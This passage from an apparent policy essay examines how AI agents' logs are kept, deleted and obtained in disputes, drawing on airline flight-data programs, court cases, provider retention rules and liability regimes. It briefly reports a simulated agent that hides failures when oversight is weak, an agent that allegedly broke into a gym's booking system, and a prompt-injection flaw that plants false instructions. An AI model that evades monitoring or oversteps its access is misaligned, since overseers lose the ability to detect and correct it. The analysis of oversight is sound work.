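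These limits leave gaps. Neither section restricts what an airline may do to a pilot after hearing a recording, so her protection from her employer depends largely on what her union has negotiated. Section 1154 limits discovery by the parties to a court case but does not mention search warrants, which Australian police used to seize the hijacking tape in 1983. American law also cannot bind a foreign court. When another country investigates a crash, the NTSB must generally withhold its records of the investigation until that country issues its final report or two years have passed, but that country's law governs what its prosecutors may do with the recording.

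### Recording flights on which nothing went wrong

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) is the routine analysis of data from ordinary flights. *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, describes how four U.S. airlines did it.

1. A device called a quick access recorder stores flight data on a removable disk or card. It holds 100 to 200 hours, compared with about 25 for the crash-protected recorder.
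2. Every 3 to 20 days, the airline collects the disk and sends it to a central office.
3. Software moves the flight number and the day of the month into a separate file with restricted access. It checks the rest of the data for 40 to 80 kinds of event, such as descending too fast on approach.
4. A team of the airline's pilots, most of them union representatives, examines each event that the software flags. In one case it dismissed a heavy use of the rudder because the aircraft had been landing in a crosswind.
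5. If the team needs to know more, the union's representative may contact the crew. The airline promises not to use the data to discipline anyone, and the crew usually becomes anonymous within seven days.
6. The airline changes its training, procedures or equipment if necessary. Three of the four airlines destroyed the detailed data within 30 days, but they kept figures on trends indefinitely.

One airline found that its aircraft were descending unusually fast towards a particular runway. Air traffic control had set the approach too high, and the FAA changed it after the airline shared its findings.

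The FAA's contractor estimated that FOQA would cost about $760,000 a year for 50 aircraft and save about twice that, $1.65m. Only $165,000 of the savings would come from fewer accidents, and the rest from fuel and engine maintenance. Yet only four American airlines had programs in 1997, compared with about 33 foreign airlines, at least eight of which had been monitoring flights for more than 25 years.

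American airlines and unions told GAO that they feared how others might use the data. The FAA or an employer might use it to punish pilots, journalists might get it from the FAA under freedom of information law, and people suing an airline might demand it in discovery. GAO found no case in which anyone suing an airline had yet demanded it in discovery.

In 1995 the FAA promised by letter not to use FOQA data against airlines or their employees. Its lawyers later concluded that a regulation could not go that far, because the agency could not ignore evidence that an aircraft was unsafe or a pilot unqualified. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000) therefore proposed to keep the right to use the data for remedial action. Airlines and unions objected strongly, and had already said they would leave the program unless they got binding protection.

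The FAA conceded in its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which bars the agency from using the data for enforcement against an airline or its employees unless the act was criminal or deliberate. To qualify, an airline must have an approved plan, send the FAA summary statistics and report any corrective action. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline ignores a problem that the data reveals, and it can still penalise violations that its inspectors discover independently.

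Twelve carriers had programs by the time of the 2001 rule, and the FAA expected the whole industry to follow within 20 years. Participation had therefore tripled in four years because airlines relied on a letter, though the FAA also helped by supplying equipment to all of the first four. The rule may have stopped those airlines from leaving, but nobody tested their threat to leave. FOQA was still voluntary in 2022, when the FAA updated its order on keeping the data from the public (*Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure*, 2022).

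FOQA is a good model for learning from mistakes but a poor one for settling disputes. The 2001 rule restricts the FAA but not people who sue, and an airline's best protection against lawsuits may be that it destroys the detailed data within weeks. If an AI agent's log were kept on the same terms, the purchasing manager's name would have been deleted before the bracket supplier complained, and the rest of the log soon afterwards.

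### Cali and Lexington

FOQA collects its data from machines, but the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) relies on people to report their own mistakes and any hazards they notice. American Airlines started its program in 1994 with the FAA and its pilots' union. A pilot who reports a minor, inadvertent violation can usually expect a letter at most, not the loss of a licence. Two federal courts disagreed about whether crash victims could obtain these reports.

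The first case arose from the December 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, which killed 159 people. The victims' lawyers wanted documents from the airline's ASAP files, and American withheld 23 of them. Marcus (1997), the judge in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, gave the documents a qualified privilege, which the victims could overcome by showing a specific need for the documents and no other way to get the information. He admitted that this would be difficult for people who did not know what the documents contained.

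In August 2006, a Comair jet crashed while trying to take off from a runway that was too short in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. Comair argued that the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) would "wither and die" if victims could obtain its reports. Judge Forester ruled against the airline in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* (2008). He compared its warnings to banging cymbals, and said that Congress or the FAA should change the rules if they wanted to keep the reports out of lawsuits.

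| Issue | Cali (1997) | Lexington (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pilots report less? | Yes, there was a genuine risk | The judge was not persuaded |
| Would a confidentiality order protect them enough? | No, because any use in a lawsuit could make pilots less candid | Yes, because the general public would not see the reports |
| What did the FAA's rules say? | The FAA had not yet issued its final rule | A court could order disclosure |
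| Result | Qualified privilege | No privilege |

The change in the FAA's rules explains part of the disagreement. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) notes that two other courts had also refused to read a privilege into those rules. One was hearing the lawsuits over the Airbus that lost its tail fin in New York in 2001.

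The Lexington ruling also tested the argument that pilots would stop reporting. The FAA and Southwest Airlines had supported Comair, and the president of the pilots' union ALPA said the ruling could destroy the reporting program, ASAP, nationwide (Claims Journal, 2008). Comair handed over the reports in March 2008 but said it would stay in the program (AINonline, 2008). ASAP survived, though some pilots may have become less candid, which would be hard to detect. A later section of the U.S. Code limits disclosure of ASAP reports and FOQA data.

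### What victims lose

In the Cali case, the victims' lawyers warned that an airline could channel every incident report through ASAP, so that nobody could prove it had known about a danger. Marcus replied that more serious errors would presumably leave records elsewhere, with regulators, air traffic controllers or the airline itself, and that minor errors would typically go unrecorded without the program. If he was right, the privilege does victims very little harm, because most of the evidence it keeps from them would not exist without it.

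*The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (Rapoport and Teich, 2011) gives examples of what secrecy can conceal. Rapoport and Teich represent crash victims, so they have an interest in open records, but their examples are specific. In 2003 a Comair crew took off from the wrong runway at Corpus Christi, Texas, and the captain reported it to the company. The FAA then recommended that pilots check their heading before takeoff to confirm they were on the right runway. A Comair captain who led a union safety committee testified that he had urged the company to add this check, but that it had not done so before the Lexington crash.

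Rapoport and Teich do not describe the captain's report from Corpus Christi as an ASAP report, so it seems to support Marcus's point that serious errors leave other records. But Comair tried to keep those other records secret too, marking more than 190,000 pages and every deposition as confidential. Forester rejected nearly all of its confidentiality claims.

Their other example concerns airlines' thunderstorm rules. In 1987 a guide by the government and the industry told pilots to stay at least three nautical miles from thunderstorms near airports. USAir had not put this distance in its manual when one of its jets crashed in a storm at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, killing 37 people. In the lawsuits that followed, the victims' lawyers obtained the thunderstorm rules of eight other airlines from the government, but a court order prevented them from publishing the rules. Five years later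 an American Airlines jet crashed after landing in a storm at Little Rock, killing 11. American's manual did not include the three-mile distance either. The public never learned how many other airlines had left it out. The authorities already had the eight sets of rules, but the secrecy kept them from passengers who might have demanded a change.

The argument that unprotected records would not exist is strongest when a person has to volunteer the information, and weaker for records that a company needs anyway. According to GAO, the court in the Charlotte litigation refused to protect USAir's safety audits because it thought competition and regulation gave airlines enough reason to audit themselves. The court let the victims use the audits but not show them to anyone outside the case.

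American states have tested a similar argument on factories. Starting with Oregon in 1993, roughly half the states passed laws offering companies a privilege for audits of their own environmental compliance, immunity from some penalties, or both. A 1998 survey of manufacturers by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that these laws led to more auditing. Factories that face inspections and fines have a reason to look for violations with or without a privilege. The survey is weaker evidence about pilots' reports, because a company can order an audit but cannot order a pilot to confess a mistake that nobody else saw.

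A badly designed privilege could also give a company most of what it would get from selective deletion. If the company in case 2 could use helpful logs and withhold harmful ones, it would gain $2.1m a year, the same amount as it would by deleting the harmful logs. A fair restriction would have to apply to the company too, or let a judge release the rest of a log once the company relied on part of it.

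### Would the bargain work for AI agents?

Most of an agent's log resembles the records a company needs anyway. The furniture maker's engineers want to know what the agent emailed and ordered whether or not a court can see it. An employee's account of what went wrong is more like a pilot's report. The purchasing manager might admit that she approved orders without reading them if she knew nobody could use the admission against her. Marcus notes that when courts protect a company's self-criticism, they typically protect opinions but not objective facts. The same distinction would protect the manager's admission but leave the agent's emails and orders open to discovery.

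Protecting the log itself would be harder to justify, because the airlines' bargain depended on conditions that most deployers do not meet. After an airline crash, the NTSB reads the recorders and publishes the relevant facts, even if they embarrass the airline. Nobody would conduct a public investigation into a $20,000 dispute over brackets. If the law kept the supplier from seeing the agent's log, perhaps no outsider would read it.

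There were also few enough airlines for the FAA to review a plan from each. In 2001 it counted 30 carriers as candidates for FOQA. No regulator could review a plan from every business that uses an agent, but one might be able to review plans from the much smaller number of companies that build agents or store their logs.

Airlines and pilots share an interest in avoiding crashes, which made it easier for them to agree on how to use the data. In the bracket dispute, any money the furniture maker saves comes from the supplier. Their interests would be closer if an outsider had planted false instructions in the contract, as an attacker could do in an email using the EchoLeak flaw. Every company with a similar agent would then benefit from a prompt and candid report.

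Victims of a plane crash have other evidence, including the flight data recorder and air traffic control's records. The bracket supplier has the agent's email and its own record of the order, but not the standing order, the clause as the agent retrieved it, or the record of what the manager approved. The bargain therefore suits reports of attacks and near misses much better than logs that may be the only evidence of what happened.

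### Protected reports of AI incidents

California already protects some reports of this kind. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and exempts the reports from public records requests. A developer might still have to produce the same information in a lawsuit, because courts can sometimes order the disclosure of information that is withheld from the public, as happened to Comair. The duty to report also doesn't extend to businesses that only use agents, such as a furniture maker whose agent gets a price wrong.

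A stronger version could follow the Flight Safety Foundation's proposal for a "qualified exception" from discovery. The exception would cover voluntary safety programs such as ASAP and FOQA, and would be similar to the existing protection for cockpit recordings. A similar rule for AI would let a judge read an incident report in private and release it only if a fair trial required it.

Casper and colleagues instead want to make developers document risks for courts and the public to examine. This might work for tests that a regulator can require and check. It would do less to reveal a mistake that only one employee knows about, because a regulator couldn't tell that her report was missing.

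## Who holds an AI agent's log

No single company would hold the whole record of the bracket order. Suppose the furniture maker rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The agent read the contract in a document store, checked the price index on a website and sent its email through a mail service. Each party keeps its part of the record under its own rules. The retention periods below for the model provider and the vendor come from OpenAI's current guide to its API, the service through which developers use its models, and from Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

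| Party | Its part of the record | How long it keeps it by default | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | What the model read and wrote, including the tool calls it requested | OpenAI: up to 30 days. Anthropic: 30 days for its most capable models | The provider |
| Agent vendor, if it uses the provider's hosted agent service | The transcript of the whole session | Until somebody deletes it | The vendor |
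| Furniture maker (the deployer) | Its own emails and orders, and any logs it exports from the agent | Its own choice, unless the law sets a minimum | The furniture maker |
| Tool operators | The requests they received and what they sent back | Each sets its own period | Each operator |
| Purchasing manager (the end user) | Usually nothing of her own | None | Nobody |

OpenAI keeps its 30-day log to catch misuse of its models, not to settle its customers' disputes. Anthropic says it does not retain conversations with its other models by default, but its console labels 30-day retention "standard", so a vendor would have to check its own account. The bracket supplier complained after two weeks, when any 30-day copy would have had about two weeks left before deletion. A court can order a provider to keep data longer, as one did in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI.

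The vendor controls the hosted transcript, which would be the best record of that night. If the vendor's own code cut off the contract before the page with the January date, the vendor holds the evidence against itself. If the model runs through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the cloud company may also keep data under its own policy.

The purchasing manager appears in the log but has little control over it. According to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*, the designated owner of a company's account manages employees' work accounts and can request exports that may include their conversations.

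### What zero data retention leaves behind

A company with zero data retention can still leave many records behind. OpenAI's arrangement covers only some of its services and excludes its hosted agent service, which may go on storing sessions. Anthropic's excludes the connector that links a model to outside tools, and also excludes hosted agents unless the customer stores the transcripts itself. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that the arrangement doesn't cover. A vendor could therefore be sincerely mistaken in promising the furniture maker that nobody stores its prompts.

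Where zero data retention works, it removes the provider's copy, so any log the vendor or deployer keeps matters more. It can also remove part of a company's audit log. Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a business retrieve its employees' sessions, does not capture sessions on their own computers if zero data retention is in effect.

In June 2026 Anthropic largely withdrew the option for its strongest models, requiring customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30-day retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms.

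In August, OpenAI previewed a way to monitor its most advanced models without retaining customers' data, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative to data retention, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have systems that let the customer hold the log. With Anthropic's system, a business can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to look. One bank that endorsed the system said that "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". With OpenAI's system, OpenAI receives only the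 type and severity of a problem, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2, released in November, among the models with 30-day retention, but eligible customers can use it with zero data retention while Anthropic introduces its system.

These changes protect confidential data, but they also remove a copy that the deployer could not delete. If the furniture maker controls both the storage and the keys, the supplier has to trust it to preserve the log. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer to investigate severe risks, but a dispute over the price of brackets is unlikely to qualify.

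### Agents outside the audit log

Business customers can also get an audit log, a central record of what their employees and agents did. OpenAI's is append-only, so nobody can quietly rewrite an entry. It is available only on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, and OpenAI keeps the entries for only 30 days. A company that wants them for longer must continuously download them, and one that never sets up the download will have a 30-day log by default.

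Some agents do not appear in these logs. In late July 2026, OpenAI's browser Atlas, which has a built-in agent, sent nothing to the audit log. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* added that Enterprise retention and deletion rules might not cover the agent's activity, and told companies not to use the browser with confidential or production data. Atlas was off by default for Enterprise customers, who have an audit log, but on by default for customers on the cheaper Business plan, who have none.

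Anthropic had a similar gap with Cowork, its agent for office tasks. In March 2026, according to an archived Anthropic help page, Cowork's activity was missing from the audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports. Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a test version for Enterprise customers that returns prompts, responses and tool activity in a single transcript. The test version still leaves out the web version of Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and sessions that run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Whether an employee's session reaches the audit log can therefore depend on how she opens the agent.

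When the log covers a session on an employee's computer, Anthropic keeps the transcript for six years unless the customer sets a different period. That is more than 70 times as long as OpenAI keeps its entries. If a supplier sued two furniture makers that had both accepted the default settings, the one using Anthropic's agent could still have its transcripts long after the other's OpenAI entries had been deleted.

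Cowork can also send a stream of events, including tool calls and human approvals, to a company's own monitoring system, though Anthropic cautions that this does not replace audit logging. According to Anthropic, Claude in Excel and Word sends its audit data to a company's own collector if the company has set one up.

Both providers publicly disclosed these gaps, and Anthropic narrowed one of them, so the gaps look more like the result of launching products before their logging was ready than like attempts to avoid creating evidence. It is harder to tell how many companies keep usable logs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents in six areas, including safety and user control. A catalogue of products can show which ones offer logging, but not how many customers turn it on or still have the log when they need it.

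### The reasoning that customers do not see

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text, partly for competitive reasons. A deployer cannot log text that it never receives. Lim (2026) writes in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* that regulated companies using another firm's model may be able to get input, output and tool logs by contract, but can rarely get internal traces. *Agentic process evidence* nevertheless describes a complete session log as including the model's chain of thought. Anthropic's description of its new session transcripts mentions prompts, responses and tool calls, but not reasoning.

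In the bracket dispute, the provider might therefore be the only company that ever had the raw trace, and might have deleted it by the time anyone asked. Losing the trace matters less if the log still shows the clause as the agent received it. An investigator could then see that the January date was there and that the agent ignored it, though not why.

### A simulation of missing records

Lim simulated an agent that sorts disputed transactions for a national payments operator, to try to work out how much each missing record matters. Lim made up 20 combinations of access, which differed in whether the operator had complete, partial or no logs, could see the model's traces, and knew which version of the model was running. Lim tested each combination with ten methods of control and three scripted agents. One agent was mostly honest, one was careless, and one chose less visible failures when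 the operator could see little. With different settings for monitoring and auditing, this came to 27,000 conditions of 50 cases each, or 1.35 million cases.

The table gives the share of failures that the operator could diagnose afterwards.

| Record | No access | Partial access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output logs | 0% | 37.41% | 78.57% |
| Model's internal traces | 50.86% | 74.69% | 100% |
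| Model version | 5.31% (the vendor may change it unannounced) | 83.00% (the vendor gives notice) | 99.87% (the version is fixed) |

These figures are much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The simulation counted a failure as diagnosed if the operator had enough evidence to reconstruct it, and Lim decided what was enough. The 0% for an operator without logs is therefore close to an assumption, and Lim says the 100% for full traces follows from how the simulation defines full access. Lim also hand-picked the 20 combinations. Those with poor logs may have been poor in other ways too, so the rise from 37% to 79% may not be due to better logs alone.

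A synthetic study can show what follows from its assumptions and suggest what to measure next, but not how often a real company could explain a wrong price, especially since the agents here were scripts, not language models. The most useful suggestion is about the model version, which takes up a few bytes in a log but made a very large difference in the simulation. If the furniture maker's agent behaves differently when engineers rerun the bracket order, they need to know whether the model has changed since the original run.

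Lim also tested a gateway, an operator-controlled checkpoint that can hold an action before it happens. Interventions succeeded 39.52% of the time with a gateway and 0.47% of the time without one. The same caveats apply, but the mechanism is plausible, and it gives deployers a reason to route an agent's actions through their own system. A gateway that can stop a $20,000 order can also record it, so a company that already wants a gateway can keep a log with little extra effort.

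### When an outsider asks for the record

An outsider who knows where the record is may still be unable to get it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. They started with cases they knew or found in a casebook and news reports, then found more by following citations and using AI search tools. This sample is reasonable for finding out what companies argue, but it isn't random, so it can't show how often outsiders fail to get records.

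Ten points kept recurring. Companies argued that a general description of the system was enough, that the developer's own tests were enough, or that a person had made the decision and the software had only helped. They also objected that the material was a trade secret, that it would expose other people's private data, or that producing it would cost too much. The two sides disagreed about what form access should take and what the company had been obliged to keep. The other two points favour the person asking: several explanations may fit the same output, and an outsider without access cannot test how well the system works.

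Together, these arguments can leave the person asking without the evidence, because she has to show why she needs it and may not be able to do that without it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest dispute to one over a rented agent's log. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, then sued Workday for discrimination. When his side asked for data on how applicants had fared, Workday replied that its customers had the data. The customers answered subpoenas by sending the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers held it. The law gave car owners formal ownership of their data to protect them, but here the customers' formal ownership gave Workday a reason to refuse. The furniture maker and its vendor could send the bracket supplier back and forth in the same way.

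Routine deletion can also go unpunished. Canada's immigration department used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook to process visa applications, and at the end of each day it deleted everything the tool had generated. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the applicants argued that Chinook had shaped the officer's decision to refuse them. The court accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way to display information, which made the deleted records seem unimportant. It said the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" but did not order the department to stop.

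The study's most systematic evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples for criminal cases. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the two sides fought over its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In the three exceptions, the defence could point to errors that an independent review had found in similar software. In the New Jersey case, the review had shown that another program left out certain data, an omission that its documentation did not mention and that could make a defendant look guiltier.

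These figures probably overstate how hard it would be to get an agent's log. Source code is a developer's most valuable secret and describes the program in general, while a log records what happened on one occasion and looks much more like an ordinary business record. Some challengers also get everything they ask for that exists. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people whose Medicaid budgets depended on a state agency's formula obtained the formula, its weights and the data behind it. They also asked for records of tests for accuracy and bias, but the agency had never run any.

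Cen and colleagues propose that judges first ask whether one side controls the evidence that the other needs. The judge would then compare the benefits and risks of the request with those of the narrowest access that would let the claimant reconstruct the claim. Finally, the company could offer a safer substitute that served equally well. For the bracket supplier, the substitute might be the transcript of one night's session instead of a year of the furniture maker's purchasing records, but this works only if someone still has the transcript.

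### Which custody favours which view

Some services store sessions until somebody deletes them, so doing nothing preserves the record. This gives some support to the hope that companies will keep full logs voluntarily. A provider's separate 30-day copy also helps a little. While it exists, a deployer that deletes its own log risks being contradicted by the provider's copy, and it would rather know what that copy contains. But this incentive ends within a month, often before a dispute has reached a lawyer.

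The view that logs will degrade fits best where the deployer holds the only copy and can set the retention period. It also fits where several companies each hold a fragment, because the log can then degrade without anyone intending it. The vendor deletes old transcripts, the provider's 30-day retention period ends, and the furniture maker is left with an email and an order. Most deployers that rent an agent and never think about its log are probably in roughly this position.

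People are most likely to succeed in resisting a record of their actions when they hold it themselves. Cowork stores the history of local sessions on the employee's own computer, where her employer cannot centrally manage or delete it. She can delete it herself, much as the pilot can pull the circuit breaker. But if her employer is an Enterprise customer, it can now retrieve a copy through the Compliance API, so she has much less to gain from deleting hers.

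The customers who objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule provide the strongest support for the fourth view, that full logs will survive where their use is restricted. They objected to an outside company holding and reading their data, not to monitoring itself, and many had long monitored their own staff. Less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic had offered them a way to avoid both the holding and the reading. These restrictions bind only the provider. The bracket supplier could still demand the log in a lawsuit, but would have to get it from the furniture maker.

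## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm

The furniture maker and the bracket supplier are disputing a contract, so it hardly matters how carefully the furniture maker ran its purchasing agent. A buyer who has promised $3.60 a bracket owes $3.60 whether or not its software was at fault. The log still matters because, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two automated systems can make a binding contract even if nobody looked at the terms. The furniture maker's best evidence may therefore be the entry showing that the supplier's system accepted $3.10.

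Harm to strangers is different because they have no contract with the agent's user or the company that built it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who told his agent to find him a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took another customer's place. A court would have to decide whether anyone must pay that customer if nobody was careless, and the value of a log depends on the answer.

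### A log under three liability rules

Suppose a deployer has ten disputes a year with $1m at stake in each, and a good log shows what happened in all of them. The agent caused the harm in eight. The deployer was careless in three of those eight, the developer was careless in two, and nobody was careless in the other three. The log also reveals two harms that no victim had noticed, one of them caused by the deployer's carelessness. As before, the log is worth $0.1m a year after costs, before counting any legal effects.

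Fault-based liability encourages careful companies to keep logs and careless ones to avoid them, because the deployer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The victim bears any other loss. A company can use a log to prove it took care, for instance by showing that it had set a spending limit and answered an alert within minutes. Suppose, as in case 1, that courts hold the deployer liable in three of the eight disputes with the log and would have held it liable in five without it. The log then saves $2m, loses $1m to the extra claim, and leaves the company $1.1m ahead. But if the deployer had been careless in six of the eight, the log would have cost it $1m in the existing disputes alone.

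Under strict liability, the deployer pays for whatever harm its agent causes, however careful it was. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that this gives the deployer reason to prevent any harm that costs less to prevent than to pay for. Evidence about how careful the deployer was no longer affects whether it is liable, but the log can still show that something else caused the harm in two of the disputes. If the deployer could have shown this in only one of them without a log, the log saves $1m. However, both of the newly discovered harms now lead to payouts, so the extra claims cost $2m. Whether the log saves the deployer money overall then depends on how much the deployer can recover from the developer for the two harms that were the developer's fault.

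| | Fault-based | Strict, full recovery from the developer | Strict, recovery capped at $50,000 a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved in disputes | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Lost to extra claims | $1.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Recovered from the developer | $0 | $2.0m | $0.1m |
| Operating benefit minus cost | $0.1m | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| Yearly gain from the log | $1.1m | $1.1m | −$0.8m |

Under strict liability, therefore, a company has less reason to worry that a log will show carelessness, but more reason to worry that it will reveal harms no one had noticed, since the company would owe damages for each of them. Carelessness can still affect the size of the payout, because punitive damages often depend on whether a company knew of the danger. Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed after the Key Largo trial.

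A third rule would divide each payment between the deployer and the developer according to fault. This example covers only the five harms that either company carelessly caused, and assumes that courts split the payment evenly when they cannot tell which company was at fault. Each company can keep records that expose the other's mistakes.

| Who keeps records that blame the other | Deployer pays | Developer pays |
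|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Only the deployer | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| Only the developer | $4.0m | $1.0m |
| Both | $3.0m | $2.0m |

The deployer saves $1m by recording the developer's mistakes, and the developer saves $1.5m by recording the deployer's, whatever the other company does. So both keep records, and the two one-sided logs together give the court a full account. The deployer would be better off if neither kept records, but it could not profit by paying the developer to agree to this, because the developer would lose every dollar the deployer saved. The two companies would share an interest in recording less only if the records also helped victims bring new claims.

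### What American law does now

American courts will mostly base liability on fault. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios in August 2026, thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. A victim would have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Negligence is harder to prove while nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable.

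A victim may not need the log to do this. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. If courts treat agents similarly, a deployer with no log would often lose when the harm looks like something a careful company would have prevented. That would raise q in the formula, so a careful deployer would gain more from having a log.

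Records of warnings are more dangerous to a company than records of actions. VandeHei and Allen (2026) make this point about AI developers in *Behind the Curtain*, arguing that those that warn most honestly leave the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They expect companies' lawyers to push for less candour, and they think companies that use agents will face lawsuits too. But they also note that a developer can cite the same warnings as proof that it took the danger seriously. Similarly, an alert in a deployer's log that the agent was changing prices could help the company if somebody acted on it, but hurt it if nobody did.

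The law of agency makes it hard for a deployer to avoid liability for what its software does. An employer generally pays for an employee's careless acts on the job, including acts it never authorised. A program is not an employee, so a court would have to apply that rule by analogy, but it can often hold the deployer liable more directly, without the analogy. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

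A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law, in force since January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system. Such a defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others.

The bill is probably less powerful than its author suggested when she called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with the argument it bars, and one of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, pointed out that it does not make a victim's case easier to prove. Two industry groups feared that courts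 would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

AB 316 still makes logs more valuable to defendants. A company could use the defense it rules out, that the AI acted autonomously, without producing any record, and perhaps more convincingly if it had none, but the remaining defenses need evidence. If the furniture maker's agent had harmed a stranger, the company might try to show that the document store had supplied a false contract, or that the vendor had changed the model overnight. It would find either fact in the log. The victim can demand the same log, and may find that the company ignored three earlier errors of the same kind.

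AB 316 does not specify how several companies should divide the damages. On a Berkeley law journal's blog, Srinivasan describes a case in which one company's agent hands part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. She argues that the statute fails to specify which of the three companies loses the defence. The wording seems to take it from all of them, since each developed or used the AI, but she is right that it does not set their shares. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a court has no good basis for setting them.

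Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also wants a standard way to identify each agent, because a victim with a perfect record of an unidentified agent's actions still wouldn't know whom to sue. One of her options for dividing liability is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise, which would give that developer the strongest reason to log the handoffs. Another is joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the companies. Whichever company paid would need the log to recover the others' shares.

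### When a contract decides who pays

Contracts often settle in advance how a loss is divided. Software vendors commonly limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous year, and in 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this. If the furniture maker pays its vendor $6,000 a year, it might recover only $6,000 of its $20,000 loss, even if the log proves that the vendor's code cut off the page with the January date.

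A cap makes the log less valuable to the deployer, as the last column of the first table shows. It also lets the vendor keep full transcripts without fearing a ruinous claim from that customer. The vendor may even want the transcripts if the contract makes the customer cover losses from misuse or from ignoring instructions, because it then needs a record of what the customer's staff typed and approved.

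The supplier never signed that contract, so the cap does not bind it. But the supplier would have trouble suing the vendor directly, because American courts generally do not allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. The cap would matter much less to someone whom an agent physically injures. A deployer that pays such a victim in full and recovers $6,000 from the vendor has good reason to negotiate a higher cap next time, and a log of past failures would help it argue for one.

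Herbosch reasons that some of the loss should stay with the deployer because a company that relies on an agent decides how closely to check it, and will check more carefully if it has to pay for mistakes. He adds that this works only if the developer tells the company accurately what the agent can and cannot do. But a deployer that checked every output by hand would get little benefit from the agent. Companies therefore need some way to show when the software was in charge and when a person was, and car regulators have already designed a recorder for this.

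### A recorder for who was driving

When switched on, an automated lane-keeping system drives a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver can override the system and must take over when it signals. After a crash, the driver has a reason to say that the system was in control, and the manufacturer has a reason to say that the driver was.

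*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires every car with such a system to carry a recorder that is separate from the event data recorder. It logs each time control changes or nearly changes, with the reason, date and time, but stores no video or continuous record of the car's speed. Each kind of entry has a rough counterpart in the purchasing agent's log.

| The car must record | Counterpart at the furniture maker |
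|---|---|
| The system switching on, and how the driver switched it off | Who started the agent's job and who stopped it |
| A request to take over, and whether the cause was a planned event, a fault or an absent driver | A request for approval, and why the agent needed one |
| The driver overriding the system with the steering, brake or accelerator | The manager changing the price before the order goes out |
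| The system reducing or suppressing the driver's input | The agent placing an order that differs from the one she approved |
| The software version at the time | The versions of the model and its instructions that night |

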